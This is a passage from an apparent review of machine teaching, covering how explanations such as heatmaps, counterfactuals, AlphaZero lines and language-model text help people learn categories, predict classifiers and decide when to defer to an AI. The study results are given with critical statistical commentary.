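All of these methods need to predict how a person will react to an example, and nobody knows exactly how people learn. Zhu and colleagues illustrate how a wrong prediction does harm. A teacher wants to convey that $y = \theta x$ with $\theta = 1$. The learner is cautious and shrinks every estimate towards zero:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + s}$$

If the teacher believes $s$ is 1, the best single example at $x = 1$ is $y = 2$, since 2/(1 + 1) = 1. But if $s$ is 2, the learner estimates $\theta$ as 2/3, and a learner that does not shrink its estimate at all gets 2. The example is also false, because the true line passes through $y = 1$ at that point. The teacher chose it only to offset the learner's shrinkage, and Zhu and colleagues note that such deliberate mislabelling may raise ethical questions in education.

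Zhu replies that the learner model only has to be "good enough". Simulations by Singla and colleagues give some support for this. When they did not know how strongly learners reacted to contradictions, STRICT worked as well with any $\alpha$ between 1 and 5 as with the correct value. But the simulated learners took their rules from the same list as the teacher, so the simulations did not test what happens when people hold a rule that is not on the list. The darkness of the lines shows how serious a missing rule can be. Patil and colleagues' near clumps also came from a learner model that was correct in most respects but wrong about memory.

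Another approach is to choose examples that work for several kinds of learner. Patil and colleagues' evenly spread set was optimal for learners with unlimited memory and nearly optimal for those with limited memory, and people did well with it. Zhu and colleagues suggest minimising the risk for the worst-served student. In a class where $s$ is 1 for some students and 2 for others, a single example at $x = 1$ with $y = 2.4$ leads the first group to 1.2 and the second to 0.8, each 0.2 away from the correct answer of 1.

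The teacher can also test the learner between examples. If a student has seen $x = 1$, $y = 2$ and then predicts 0.67 for $x = 1$, the student's $s$ is 2. Showing the same example again brings the estimate to (2 + 2)/(1 + 1 + 2) = 1. Real answers are noisy, so estimating $s$ for a person would take more questions. Johns and colleagues follow the same idea without assuming any particular way of learning, but they do assume that the software's measure of image similarity matches the student's. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how people and learning software exchange information, cites work from 2018 that relaxes the assumption of a shared representation. *Unlearn What You Have Learned* (2018) adapts teaching to crowdworkers whose memory of earlier examples fades.

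More recent work tries to adapt teaching to different types of student. In *Sherpa* (2026), a language model teaches mathematics to simulated students, most of whom respond only to a particular style of teaching. The students solved 36% of the problems unaided, 48.6% after lessons from the untrained teacher and 69.0% after lessons from the best trained version. One type of student improved from 55.1% to 77.1%, but another improved only from 40.6% to 51.8%. No people took part, so whether the result applies to real students depends on how well the simulated types match them.

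The learner's beliefs about the teacher also matter. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, cite research in which chosen examples worked best when learners knew that someone had picked the examples to help them. A learner who knows this may wonder why the teacher picked two lines of almost the same length, and infer that the boundary lies between them. But according to *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, the benefit can disappear if the teacher does not choose examples the way the learner expects. People would be mistaken, for example, to read meaning into randomly selected reviews.

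If people chose their own examples, a learner model would be unnecessary, but they would need about ten examples instead of two in the threshold problem. They would also have to know which examples are informative. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a preregistered trial of teaching this skill in three settings, one of them a binary search through a list. Some participants practised with visual feedback alone, while others also read software-generated explanations of a good strategy. The explanations did not improve people's ability to select informative examples or to transfer what they had learnt.

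## Whether explanations improve teaching examples

The teaching methods in the previous section show learners an example and its correct label, but leave them to work out which part of the example the label depends on. A highlight can point to that part. Lai and colleagues could not tell whether the highlights in their tutorials helped, because no group studied the same reviews without them. Several image studies have made this comparison.

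A highlight meant to help people predict a model's output should show whatever the model uses, sensible or not. When the goal is to teach people to identify butterfly species, the highlight should show the parts that distinguish the species, and the model is only a tool for finding them. If a network relied on the flowers behind the butterfly, a heatmap that correctly showed this would teach people the wrong thing.

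In theory, a good highlight can reduce the number of examples a learner needs by a few. Suppose a learner who reasons perfectly might notice 64 features in each image, each feature occurs in a random half of the images, and one feature determines the label. Each labelled image rules out about half of the remaining wrong features, so after six images only about one of the 63 wrong features is left. Highlighting the right feature in the first image would rule out all 63 at once. People cannot keep track of 64 possibilities, so a highlight might help them more than it helps this learner, or less if it is vague.

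### How EXPLAIN chooses images with clear heatmaps

Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, added heatmaps to STRICT, the method that models learners as switching between rules. In their version, called EXPLAIN, the learner labels an image, then sees the correct label and a heatmap that flashes on and off over the image every half second. The heatmaps come from a network trained on the same categories and show which regions count towards the correct label.

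EXPLAIN adds two factors to STRICT's formula for the probability that a learner holds rule $h$ after the teaching set $T$:

$$P(h \mid T) \propto P(h) \prod_{\substack{x \in T\\ h \text{ wrong on } x}} \frac{1}{1+\exp(\alpha\,|h(x)|)} \;\prod_{x \in T} E(e_x)\,D(x)$$

$$E(e) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,\text{diff}(e))}, \qquad D(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\gamma\,\text{dist}(x))}$$

Here $e_x$ is the heatmap for image $x$, $\text{diff}(e)$ is how hard the heatmap is to interpret, and $\text{dist}(x)$ is how far the image lies from others of its class. EXPLAIN favors images for which both factors are small. It includes $\text{dist}(x)$ because STRICT tended to select outliers.

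Nobody rated the difficulty of the heatmaps in the main experiments. EXPLAIN estimates it from their entropy:

$$\text{diff}(e) = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j \log e_j$$

where $e_j$ is the strength of the heatmap at pixel $j$, from 0 to 1, and $J$ is the number of pixels. A crisp map, with every pixel at 0 or 1, has a difficulty of 0. A map with every pixel at one half has a difficulty of 0.35. At the setting used in the experiments, $\beta = 1$, these maps give $E$ values of 0.50 and 0.59 (before an adjustment that puts the classes on an equal footing), so the preference for clear maps is fairly mild. Entropy also cannot tell a crisp map of the right spot from a crisp map of the wrong one.

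The formula does not model what a heatmap teaches. As printed, its two new factors multiply every rule's weight equally, so they cancel when the weights are divided by their sum to give probabilities. They affect only the choice of image, because the search compares the weights before that division. Mac Aodha and colleagues describe a different intention, which is that a clear explanation should make the learner more willing to drop a contradicted rule. In either case, a clear heatmap on a butterfly's wing counts equally against a rule about wings and a rule about antennae.

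### Butterflies, eyes and Chinese characters

Mac Aodha and colleagues tested EXPLAIN on Mechanical Turk with images of five butterfly species, three retinal conditions in medical scans, and three handwritten Chinese characters. About 40 people in each group studied 20 images and then classified 20 new ones without heatmaps or feedback. The table gives their average test accuracy in per cent.

| Subject | Random images, labels only | Random images with heatmaps | STRICT, labels only | EXPLAIN, with heatmaps |
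|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Retinal scans | 51.1 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
| Chinese characters | 47.1 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 46.4 |

The first two columns isolate the effect of the heatmaps, since the software chose the images at random for both groups. Heatmaps added 2.1 points for butterflies, 11.5 for retinal scans and 11.9 for characters. Mac Aodha and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences. With 40 people per group and 20 test images per person, the standard error of the difference between two groups is at least 2.4 points, so the butterfly gain could easily be chance. The other two gains are probably real unless people's scores varied enormously. The test had no heatmaps, so people could not have scored well just by following the colours.

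EXPLAIN's choice of images had less consistent effects. Compared with random images that also had heatmaps, the images it chose raised accuracy by about 10 points for retinal scans but lowered it by more than 12 points for characters. Mac Aodha and colleagues partly attribute the drop to the fourth image in the sequence. It showed the same character as the third, "grass", but looked very different, and most people got it wrong. Everyone taught by EXPLAIN saw this image at the same point, whereas random selection gave each person a different sequence.

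To fix the method, Mac Aodha and colleagues had 51 workers group the characters by appearance, then measured similarity from these groupings instead of the network's features. They also inspected all 717 heatmaps by hand and marked 128 as bad. With both changes, learners taught with EXPLAIN scored 65.4%, compared with 53.1% for learners taught with STRICT and the same similarity measure.

STRICT had scored 51.9% with the original measure, so the new measure alone hardly helped it. The hand-marked heatmaps are therefore a likely source of EXPLAIN's recovery, though the new measure may matter more when heatmaps are present. The researchers made these changes after seeing the method fail on the same characters, so a fair test would apply them to a new subject.

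### When an explanation can correct the learner's attention

In *Near-Optimal Machine Teaching via Explanatory Teaching Sets*, Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) modelled what an explanation teaches. They split the learner's rule into an attention function, which picks the features that matter, and a decision function, which turns those features into a label. In this model, an explanation gives the correct features in addition to the correct label, so it can show learners that they relied on the wrong features even when they got the label right.

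The learner in the previous section sorts lines by darkness when the real rule is length. Labels alone never correct this mistake if both rules fit every teaching example. Suppose the teacher thinks the learner is equally likely to attend to length or darkness, and that each explanation cuts the weight of any attention function it contradicts to a tenth. One explanation that marks length then lowers the probability that the learner attends to darkness from 50% to 9%, and a second lowers it to 1%. Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues prove that for some problems, the best teaching with labels alone is arbitrarily worse than the best teaching with explanations. If the learner already attends to the right features, their method, NOTES, reduces to STRICT.

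NOTES uses features that people can name, such as the size of a head, and finds the relevant ones by running LIME on the teacher's classifier. In the human experiments, arrows pointed to these features in the image. The five tasks were to tell apart two kinds of invented alien, two kinds of invented bug, and three pairs of similar birds. About 30 workers per method studied 5 to 12 images and then classified 12 without feedback.

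NOTES clearly outperformed the other methods with simulated learners, whose possible rules the software knew. With people, the gains were smaller, and Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues report only that NOTES came "within the top two" of three methods on each task, so it was never the worst. No human group saw randomly chosen images with arrows, so even a clear win would not have shown whether the arrows or the selection of images caused it.

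In the bug task, one kind of bug had a medium-sized head and body, and the other did not. People found the small differences in size hard to notice. An arrow pointing to the head shows learners where to look, but they still have to see that the head is medium-sized and work out that medium size matters.

### Heatmaps and counterfactuals for telling birds apart

When two birds are very similar, a heatmap may mark the same parts on both. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, therefore looked for what would have to change for a network to give the other label. They took VGG-16, an image network that correctly labelled 79.4% of test photographs from 200 species, and used its internal representation of each photograph, a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Given a photograph of each species, the method works as follows:

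1. Replace one cell of the first photograph's grid with one cell of the second's, and record how likely the network now finds the second species.
2. Try all 49 × 49 pairs of cells, and keep the replacement that raises this likelihood most.
3. Repeat with the remaining cells until the network's label changes.

This took 5.3 replacements on average for similar species. The learner sees the two photographs with the swapped regions marked, such as the beak on each bird. The regions were nearly always on the birds, but they showed the same body part in both photographs only 20% of the time. In one published example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

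Goyal and colleagues tested these explanations as teaching aids with 26 graduate students in machine learning, who each did about six short sessions. Each session covered two species, labeled Alpha and Bravo, with nine training photographs and five test photographs. During training, the students could compare each photograph with an example of each species, and they saw an explanation only after a wrong answer. In one comparison condition, they instead saw a heatmap made with Grad-CAM, a gradient method. In the other, they were told only that their answer was wrong, which revealed the right label because there were only two options.

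| Feedback after an error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 71.09% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 74.29% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 78.77% |

The results fall in the order Goyal and colleagues had hoped for, but the differences are not significant at the usual 95% confidence level. The advantage of counterfactual explanations reached 87% confidence over labels alone and 51% over heatmaps (p values of roughly .13 and .49). This is some evidence that counterfactual explanations help, but almost none that they teach better than heatmaps. Goyal and colleagues call for further study of that comparison.

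The students were also not lay users. In a small follow-up, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning did five sessions each and scored 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactual explanations. Even if the 225 test answers were independent and evenly split between the two conditions, the difference would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the 10.7-point gain also falls short of 95% confidence. The gain is still similar in size to those from heatmaps on retinal scans and characters.

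### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In all of these tasks, human experts already knew the categories. A model can also be better than any human expert, and then nobody can say which features a highlight should mark. AlphaZero, for example, is a program that learnt chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of the program's ideas to four of the world's best players, using selected positions.

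AlphaZero's network represents a position as a long list of numbers, $z$. A concept, in this study, is a direction $v$ in that space that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from the lines it considered and rejected:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \;\text{ for all } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the positions after $t$ moves of the chosen and the rejected line. Minimising $\|v\|_1$ keeps most entries of $v$ at zero. Positions in which the same $v$ separates the lines then serve as teaching examples for that concept.

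Most concepts found this way were not useful for teaching. Schut and colleagues tested each one on a student network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same best move as the later version in the relevant positions. They trained the student on some of a concept's positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. Another step removed concepts that could be explained as well with human games as with AlphaZero's.

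Each grandmaster first chose moves in positions covering three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's best lines of play, and finally chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. They never saw a concept's name or description. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
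| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47% correct. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because those changes with that average would have an ordinary standard error of at least 0.3. A sign test, which counts only the direction of the changes, gives a p value of .11 for eight rises and two falls.

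The study had no human control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have prompted the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, although they think players at this level are less susceptible to this. A group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have tested for this effect. The study used this control for the student network but not for the grandmasters, as there were only four of them and the analysis took hours. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

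In one of the positions, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation White later gives up the queen, which works only because that pawn has moved. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four positions at first and two afterwards.

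The teaching apparently failed to convey another concept, accepting a loss of material to gain space. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), reports that a player found AlphaZero's move in one position before the teaching and missed it in another afterwards. It also reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the last round but chose a different one. The scores may therefore understate what the players had noticed.

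The positions came without words or highlights, but they were more than labelled examples because AlphaZero's lines showed how the opponent might reply and sometimes what would happen after a more natural move. These lines are an explanation for a grandmaster, who can see from the continuation why the first move was good, but most people could not see this.

### Explanations that language models wrote

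If a model's knowledge can be put into words, a written explanation might teach it to people who cannot work it out from examples. The 2025 trial in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tested this with a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best test comes closest to halving the list of suspect parts. With eight suspect parts, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven yields 0.54 bits.

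A program learnt this strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turned the rules into plain English. The researchers analysed 144 online participants. Of these, 40 practised with visual feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by an expert. Both groups with explanations also saw highlights in the feedback. Everyone then chose tests in circuits, water pipes and ordered lists.

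Average scores did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the three settings (p = .32, .85 and .41). Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the expert's explanations led to better choices in circuits than practice alone (p = .046) or the language models' explanations (p = .038). The language models' explanations did no better than practice alone (p = .75). This subgroup analysis was exploratory, so the expert's advantage needs confirming.

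The expert's explanations were brief and kept to the central rule, while the language models' were longer and more elaborate. Three language models acting as judges, two of which had also written explanations, preferred the elaborate style. They had rated such explanations above hand-written templates from two earlier studies, although those templates had helped people learn. Newer models might write better explanations, but a high rating from another model would not be evidence of that.

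Length can only partly explain why some explanations taught people something and others did not. Heatmaps helped most when beginners did not know where to look but could recognise what was there. The retinal scans were all aligned, and the heatmaps for a Chinese character tended to mark the same part of it each time, so people could look in the same place in the next image. Butterflies appear at every angle, and people who learned from labels alone already identified about two thirds of them correctly. The invented bugs' heads and bodies were easy to find, and the arrows did not help people judge their size.

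Whether learners can use an explanation also seems to depend on what they already know. Grandmasters could learn from lines of play alone, and the expert's short rule for circuits helped only people who had started well. Only the circuit trial compared stronger and weaker learners given the same explanations, so for the other tasks this is a guess.

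## Teaching people to predict a model and to know when it errs

Lessons for people who work with a network teach its behaviour, including its mistakes, which a student of butterflies has no need to learn. A lesson works if people afterwards predict the network's outputs better or know better when to overrule them.

### One rule for choosing images and pixels

Bayesian Teaching is a kind of machine teaching that puts the learner model into a single formula. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the probability that the teacher shows explanation $x$ as

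$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

Here $\Theta$ is what the learner should come to believe, such as "the model called this photograph a flagpole". The learner model $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$ is the probability that the learner believes this after seeing explanation $x$. $P(x)$ is the teacher's initial preference, for example for simple explanations, and the sum runs over every explanation the teacher could show. If $P(x)$ is the same for all of them, the teacher shows one explanation twice as often as another if it is twice as likely to lead the learner to $\Theta$.

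Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, applied this to a version of the image classifier ResNet-50. People saw a photograph and two labels, and predicted which label the classifier had chosen. As an explanation, they could see four training images, two for each label. The learner model asks which pair the photograph $d$ resembles more:

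$$P_L = \frac{f(d \mid \text{pair for the model's label})}{f(d \mid \text{pair for the model's label}) + f(d \mid \text{pair for the other label})}$$

To calculate $f$, the software turns each image into a list of features with ResNet-50 and treats each category as a bell curve in the space of features. For a single feature $u$, and a pair of images with values $u_1$ and $u_2$, the curve has

$$\text{mean } \frac{\psi\,(u_1+u_2)}{2\psi+1}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{\psi}{2\psi+1}+1$$

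where $\psi$ says how far apart the categories lie compared with the spread inside one.

Suppose the photograph shows a barn with a weathervane, and the classifier has called it a flagpole. The feature measures thin upright shapes, the photograph has a value of 1, and $\psi$ is 1 (all invented). Two barns with values of −1 and −2 give a curve centred on −1. Two flagpoles with values of 1 and 2 give a curve centred on 1, where the photograph lies, and the learner model assigns "flagpole" a probability of 82%. Two more extreme flagpoles, at 4 and 5, give a curve centred on 3, which is as far from the photograph as the barns' curve is, so the probability falls to 50%. The moderate flagpoles are therefore the better explanation. With real photographs there are around 100 billion possible sets of four, and the researchers found that a random sample of about a million was usually enough.

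The same formula selects pixels. The explanation is now a mask that hides part of the photograph, and the learner is ResNet-50 looking at what remains. The software draws 1,000 random masks $m_i$, records the probability $g_i$ that ResNet-50 gives the label through each one, and averages the masks:

$$\text{map} = \frac{\sum_i g_i\, m_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

If ResNet-50 gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.8 when a mask reveals only the weathervane, 0.1 when it reveals only the building and 0.5 when it reveals both, the weathervane scores (0.8 + 0.5)/1.4, or 0.93, and the building scores (0.1 + 0.5)/1.4, or 0.43. Yang and colleagues average the masks instead of taking the best one because, in a photograph of seven goldfish, the best mask might reveal only one. The result is a RISE heatmap, which other researchers had already invented without teaching in mind.

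Neither learner model resembles a person very closely. A person looking at the barn already believes it is a barn and tends to expect the classifier to label it as one. The learner model for images does not include that belief and only compares the photograph with four others. The learner model for pixels is the same network the person is trying to understand.

### Predicting 150 photographs, two thirds of them errors

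The participants were 631 workers on Mechanical Turk, spread over 15 combinations of labels, examples and maps. Each predicted the classifier's answers for 150 photographs and got no feedback. The classifier had labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. For the incorrect ones, participants chose between the true label and the classifier's label.

The main comparison is between 76 people who saw only the photograph and the two labels and 66 who also saw helpful examples and maps. The table gives the percentage of the classifier's answers that each group predicted.

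| Photographs | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 49.83 | 55.04 |
| Classifier wrong (100) | 32.54 | 43.98 |
| Classifier right (50) | 85.26 | 78.90 |

All three differences are statistically significant. Pure belief projection by someone who recognises everything would produce scores of 100% where the classifier is right, 0% where it is wrong and 33% overall. People who saw no explanation came close to these scores, and the explanation moved people only slightly away from them. Someone who always picked the label that did not fit the photograph would have scored 67%, well above either group, but participants could not know this because the instructions said only that "the robot" sometimes makes mistakes.

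The overall gain depends on how many errors the researchers put into the test. Explanations added 11.44 points where the classifier was wrong and cost 6.36 points where it was right. If these rates carried over to a model that errs in a share $e$ of cases, the explanation would raise overall accuracy only if

$$11.44\,e > 6.36\,(1-e), \quad \text{that is, } e > 0.357$$

The reported rates imply that the full explanation would help people predict a model that errs in more than about 36% of cases, and would hurt with a more accurate one. For a model that errs in 10% of cases, people would correctly predict 80.0% of its answers without the explanation and 75.4% with it. These figures are calculated from the reported rates and are not results of the experiment. People might still prefer the explanation if missing an error is much worse than doubting a correct answer.

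Some of the gain on errors may come from people doubting the classifier more in general. Suppose the people without explanations had switched a random 7.5% of their "true label" predictions. They would then have matched the other group's 78.90% where the classifier was right, and scored 37.6% where it was wrong. The group with explanations scored 43.98% where it was wrong, so by this estimate about 6 of the 11 points came from knowing which answers to doubt. Under a standard model in psychology, in which people doubt the most doubtful-looking cases first, even less of the gain comes from this knowledge. In that model, $d'$ measures how well people tell two kinds of case apart, and it rises only from about 0.60 to 0.65. Both calculations use group averages and are rough.

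Yang and colleagues called a set of images helpful only if it led the learner model to the classifier's answer with a probability above 80%. People who saw those images and maps gave the classifier's answer 55% of the time, far less often than the learner model predicted.

### What the maps did and what the examples did

Across all conditions, maps raised people's odds of correctly predicting the classifier's output by about half when it was wrong and cut them by about 40% when it was right. Maps therefore made people more likely to expect an error, whether or not there was one. In the barn photograph, for example, someone who knows what barns look like can see that the map highlights the weathervane more than the building and suspect a mistake.

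Overall, examples had no significant effect on how well people predicted the classifier's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. But when the classifier was right, the odds of a correct prediction were about twice as high with helpful images as with "random" ones ($\beta$ = 0.77). When it was wrong, the difference between the two kinds of images was close to zero (p = .08).

Yang and colleagues chose the "random" images so that the learner model's probability of reaching the classifier's answer was spread evenly from 0 to 1, rather than drawing them at random from the two categories. About half of the sets therefore pointed to the wrong answer. The comparison shows that helpful images beat a mixture of helpful and misleading ones, but not that they beat ordinary images of a barn and a flagpole. Since examples as a whole added nothing, much of the gap could come from harm done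 by the misleading sets.

The learner model also failed on the classifier's errors, where people most needed help. Its predictions were related to people's success only when the classifier was correct (p = .89 for the errors). Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as well calibrated to human users. Their analysis accounted for differences between people, but the only differences between photographs it accounted for were category and familiarity, so its very small p values may not hold for a new set of photographs.

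Familiarity helps explain why maps and examples worked on different cases. Seven raters judged how familiar each pair of categories was. People were worse at predicting errors on familiar categories, as belief projection implies, and maps weakened this effect. Examples were most useful when the categories were unfamiliar and the classifier was right, since someone who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart can still compare pictures. In a separate task, 74 people chose which of two pairs of images had influenced the classifier more. They chose helpful pairs over misleading ones 64% of the time, but over randomly drawn ones only 53%.

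The people who got explanations saw them for the same photograph they were judging, and the software had used the classifier's answer to produce them. A system that can do this could also just display the answer. The experiment therefore tests whether people can read such explanations, but it doesn't show whether they would do better on the next photograph without an explanation.

### Teaching people when to hand a question over

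A person who works with a model usually has to decide whether to use its answer, rather than guess what the answer will be. Before the work began, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach people to make that decision. They then tested them with no explanation on the screen.

Their learner model describes how a person decides between answering a question and handing it to the AI. The person starts with a habit, $g_0$, and learns an action $r_i$ from each teaching example $z_i$. For a new case $z$, the person recalls the examples that are similar enough:

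$$r(z) = \begin{cases} \text{weighted vote of the examples with } K(z, z_i) > \gamma_i & \text{if there are any}\\ g_0(z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$K$ measures similarity, so closer examples get more weight in the vote. The threshold $\gamma_i$ sets how far the person generalises from example $i$, so each lesson covers a region around its example. Outside all of these regions, the person keeps their old habit.

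The software chooses examples from cases where it knows how often the person and the AI err:

1. For each case, it works out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.
2. It tries every case as a teaching example, with regions of different sizes, and calculates how many errors the person and the AI together would then make.
3. It keeps the example and region that remove the most errors, and repeats.

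In the strict version, every case in a region must require the same action. The method is then guaranteed to remove at least 63% of the errors that the best possible set of the same size would remove. SP-LIME's greedy search has the same guarantee for covering words.

A small invented case shows how this differs from covering words. An AI and a person face 100 questions:

| Topic | Questions | Person right | AI right |
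|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| Music | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Plants | 40 | 24 | 0 |

The best example to teach with depends on what the person would have done without it. A person who never uses the AI makes 40 errors. A lesson that the AI is good at soccer removes 16 of them, one about music removes 8, and one about plants removes none, because this person already answers the plant questions correctly. For someone who always uses the AI and also makes 40 errors, the lesson about plants removes 24 and the other two remove none.

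Simulated learners did better when the teaching software had more information about them. In one test, the learners were more accurate than the AI but used it too often. After 30 examples, their accuracy was 6.4 percentage points below the best possible when the software had information on their habits and error rates, 6.9 points below when it lacked information on their habits, and 13.5 points below when it lacked information on which questions they could answer. With no teaching, the gap was 16.7 points. In another simulation, on small photographs, learners reached 96.3% accuracy with four examples chosen by the method and 94.6% with four chosen only to cover the data. With 14 examples, both methods reached 96.5%.

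### Fifty people write down what they learnt

The human experiment used questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Mozannar and colleagues first analysed the errors of a real question-answering model, but found only a few small regions where it failed. So they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. This made the lessons easy to check but removed the main difficulty, because the real model's errors did not fall into neat topics that a person could learn.

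Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk studied nine examples. For each one, a worker

1. answered the question or let the AI answer it
2. saw the correct answer and the AI's answer
3. saw two more examples that marked the edge of the region, one just inside and one just outside, together with ten typical words that LIME had picked out
4. wrote a sentence about when to trust the AI, such as "AI is bad at chemistry and flowers, but not on geology or geography".

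Fifty others studied 18 examples, selected by LIME's method and shown with highlights. They answered nine of these and wrote lessons about them, but saw no neighbouring examples and no description of a region. Everyone then faced 15 new questions, of which the AI would get 7 right and 8 wrong. Workers in both groups could reread their lessons but could not see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. A third group of 50 had no teaching but could see the AI's answer. The scores measure how much the wording of the final answer overlaps with that of the correct one, and a perfect match scores 100.

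| | New method | LIME's examples | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people handed over | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share handed over | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |

Taught people did not score higher overall than the untaught group, who had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. They did score significantly higher than both other groups on the questions they chose to answer themselves. On the questions they handed to the AI, they scored 50.7. Handing over questions at random would be expected to score 46.7, the AI's average, so they had hardly learnt which questions the AI could answer.

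In the group, 25 of the 50 people wrote accurate lessons, compared with 14 of the 50 who studied LIME's examples (p = .02). The other 25 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, about the wrong thing or irrelevant. For example, "AI is good at people" is too broad if the AI is good only at musicians. People with accurate lessons scored significantly higher overall than the rest (62.8 compared with 53.5), but they may simply have been more careful workers.

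Writing an accurate lesson also did not ensure that people used the AI well. Those who had written one scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed over to the AI, although it made no mistakes on the topics where they had recommended using it. If they had followed their lessons exactly and scored 60 on everything else, they would have averaged nearly 80.

The experiment provides little evidence about the selection method. The software had no information about these people's habits or abilities, and the simulations went badly under that condition. Its nine examples came from nine different topics, so a teacher who picked one question from each topic would have produced much the same set. The advantage over LIME's examples probably came more from the edge cases and typical words, which showed people when each lesson applied, than from how the examples were selected.

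### Rules that software finds and words

If half of all learners describe the region wrongly, software could write the description for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a system that does this. It needs a set of cases with the true answers, the AI's answers, people's own answers, and a record of when people relied on the AI. From these it looks for a region $N$, a neighbourhood of similar cases, in which one instruction ("use the AI" or "ignore the AI") would improve most on what people already do:

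$$\text{gain}(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \big[\text{loss from people's habit on case } i - \text{loss from the instruction on case } i\big]$$

A region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same instruction has to be right for most of its cases.

A language model then receives captions of 15 cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a description of the region. The software looks for counterexamples, which are cases outside the region that fit the description and cases inside that don't, adds them to the lists and has the model write a new description. One region consisted of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the emptiness, because captions don't note the absence of cars. After the software added a busy city street as a counterexample, the description became "driving on a clear and uncongested highway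 during the night in various weather conditions". Comparison with a case outside the region revealed the absence of traffic as a feature, which a heatmap of the highway alone could not have shown.

People learn these rules in an onboarding phase. They first practise the task and read a card with facts about the AI and about human performance. For spotting traffic lights in blurred road photographs, the card lists an accuracy of 78% for the AI and 72% for people. The AI reaches 90% when there are more than five traffic lights but only 62% when there are one to four. In each lesson, the person then judges a case, gets feedback, and sees the rule, the success rates of people and the AI in that region, and a gallery of cases from it. At the end, people repeat the lessons they got wrong.

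Onboarding raised the accuracy of people working on traffic lights with an object-detection network by 5.2% compared with no onboarding, a significant increase. On multiple-choice exam questions with advice from GPT-3.5, onboarding had no effect, and showing people the rules' recommendations without onboarding made them less accurate. The reason for these results is not obvious, since Mozannar, Lee and colleagues had deliberately included subjects in which GPT-3.5 did much better or much worse than average, so there were strengths and weaknesses to learn. The traffic-light comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the practice with feedback that came with them.

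The rules may be inaccurate. The researchers planted regions of good and bad performance and compared them with the regions the software found. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the software scored 0.02 for road photographs, 0.07 for everyday photographs and 0.17 for exam questions. Following the rules can still reduce errors. On real road photographs, someone who followed ten learned rules exactly would have erred 17.8% of the time, compared with 19.0% for rules from a simple clustering method. But a rule can help on average without describing where the AI fails, and a person who assumes it does will draw wrong conclusions about cases near its edge.

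### Reading about an agent or practising with it

Onboarding of this kind mixes written facts with practice. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, with 60 people from a university, nearly all of whom regularly played video games. In the study's game, a person and an AI agent each fly an aircraft and try to identify targets and weapons within four minutes. To identify a weapon, an aircraft must fly into its range. The agent runs on fixed rules, not a trained network. It takes less damage than the person and obeys commands about where and what to search.

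One group of 20 read a six-page document about how the agent makes decisions and what it does well and badly. Another group played a practice round with the agent. The control group learnt only how to give commands. All three groups then played four rounds with the agent.

| | Control | Document | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
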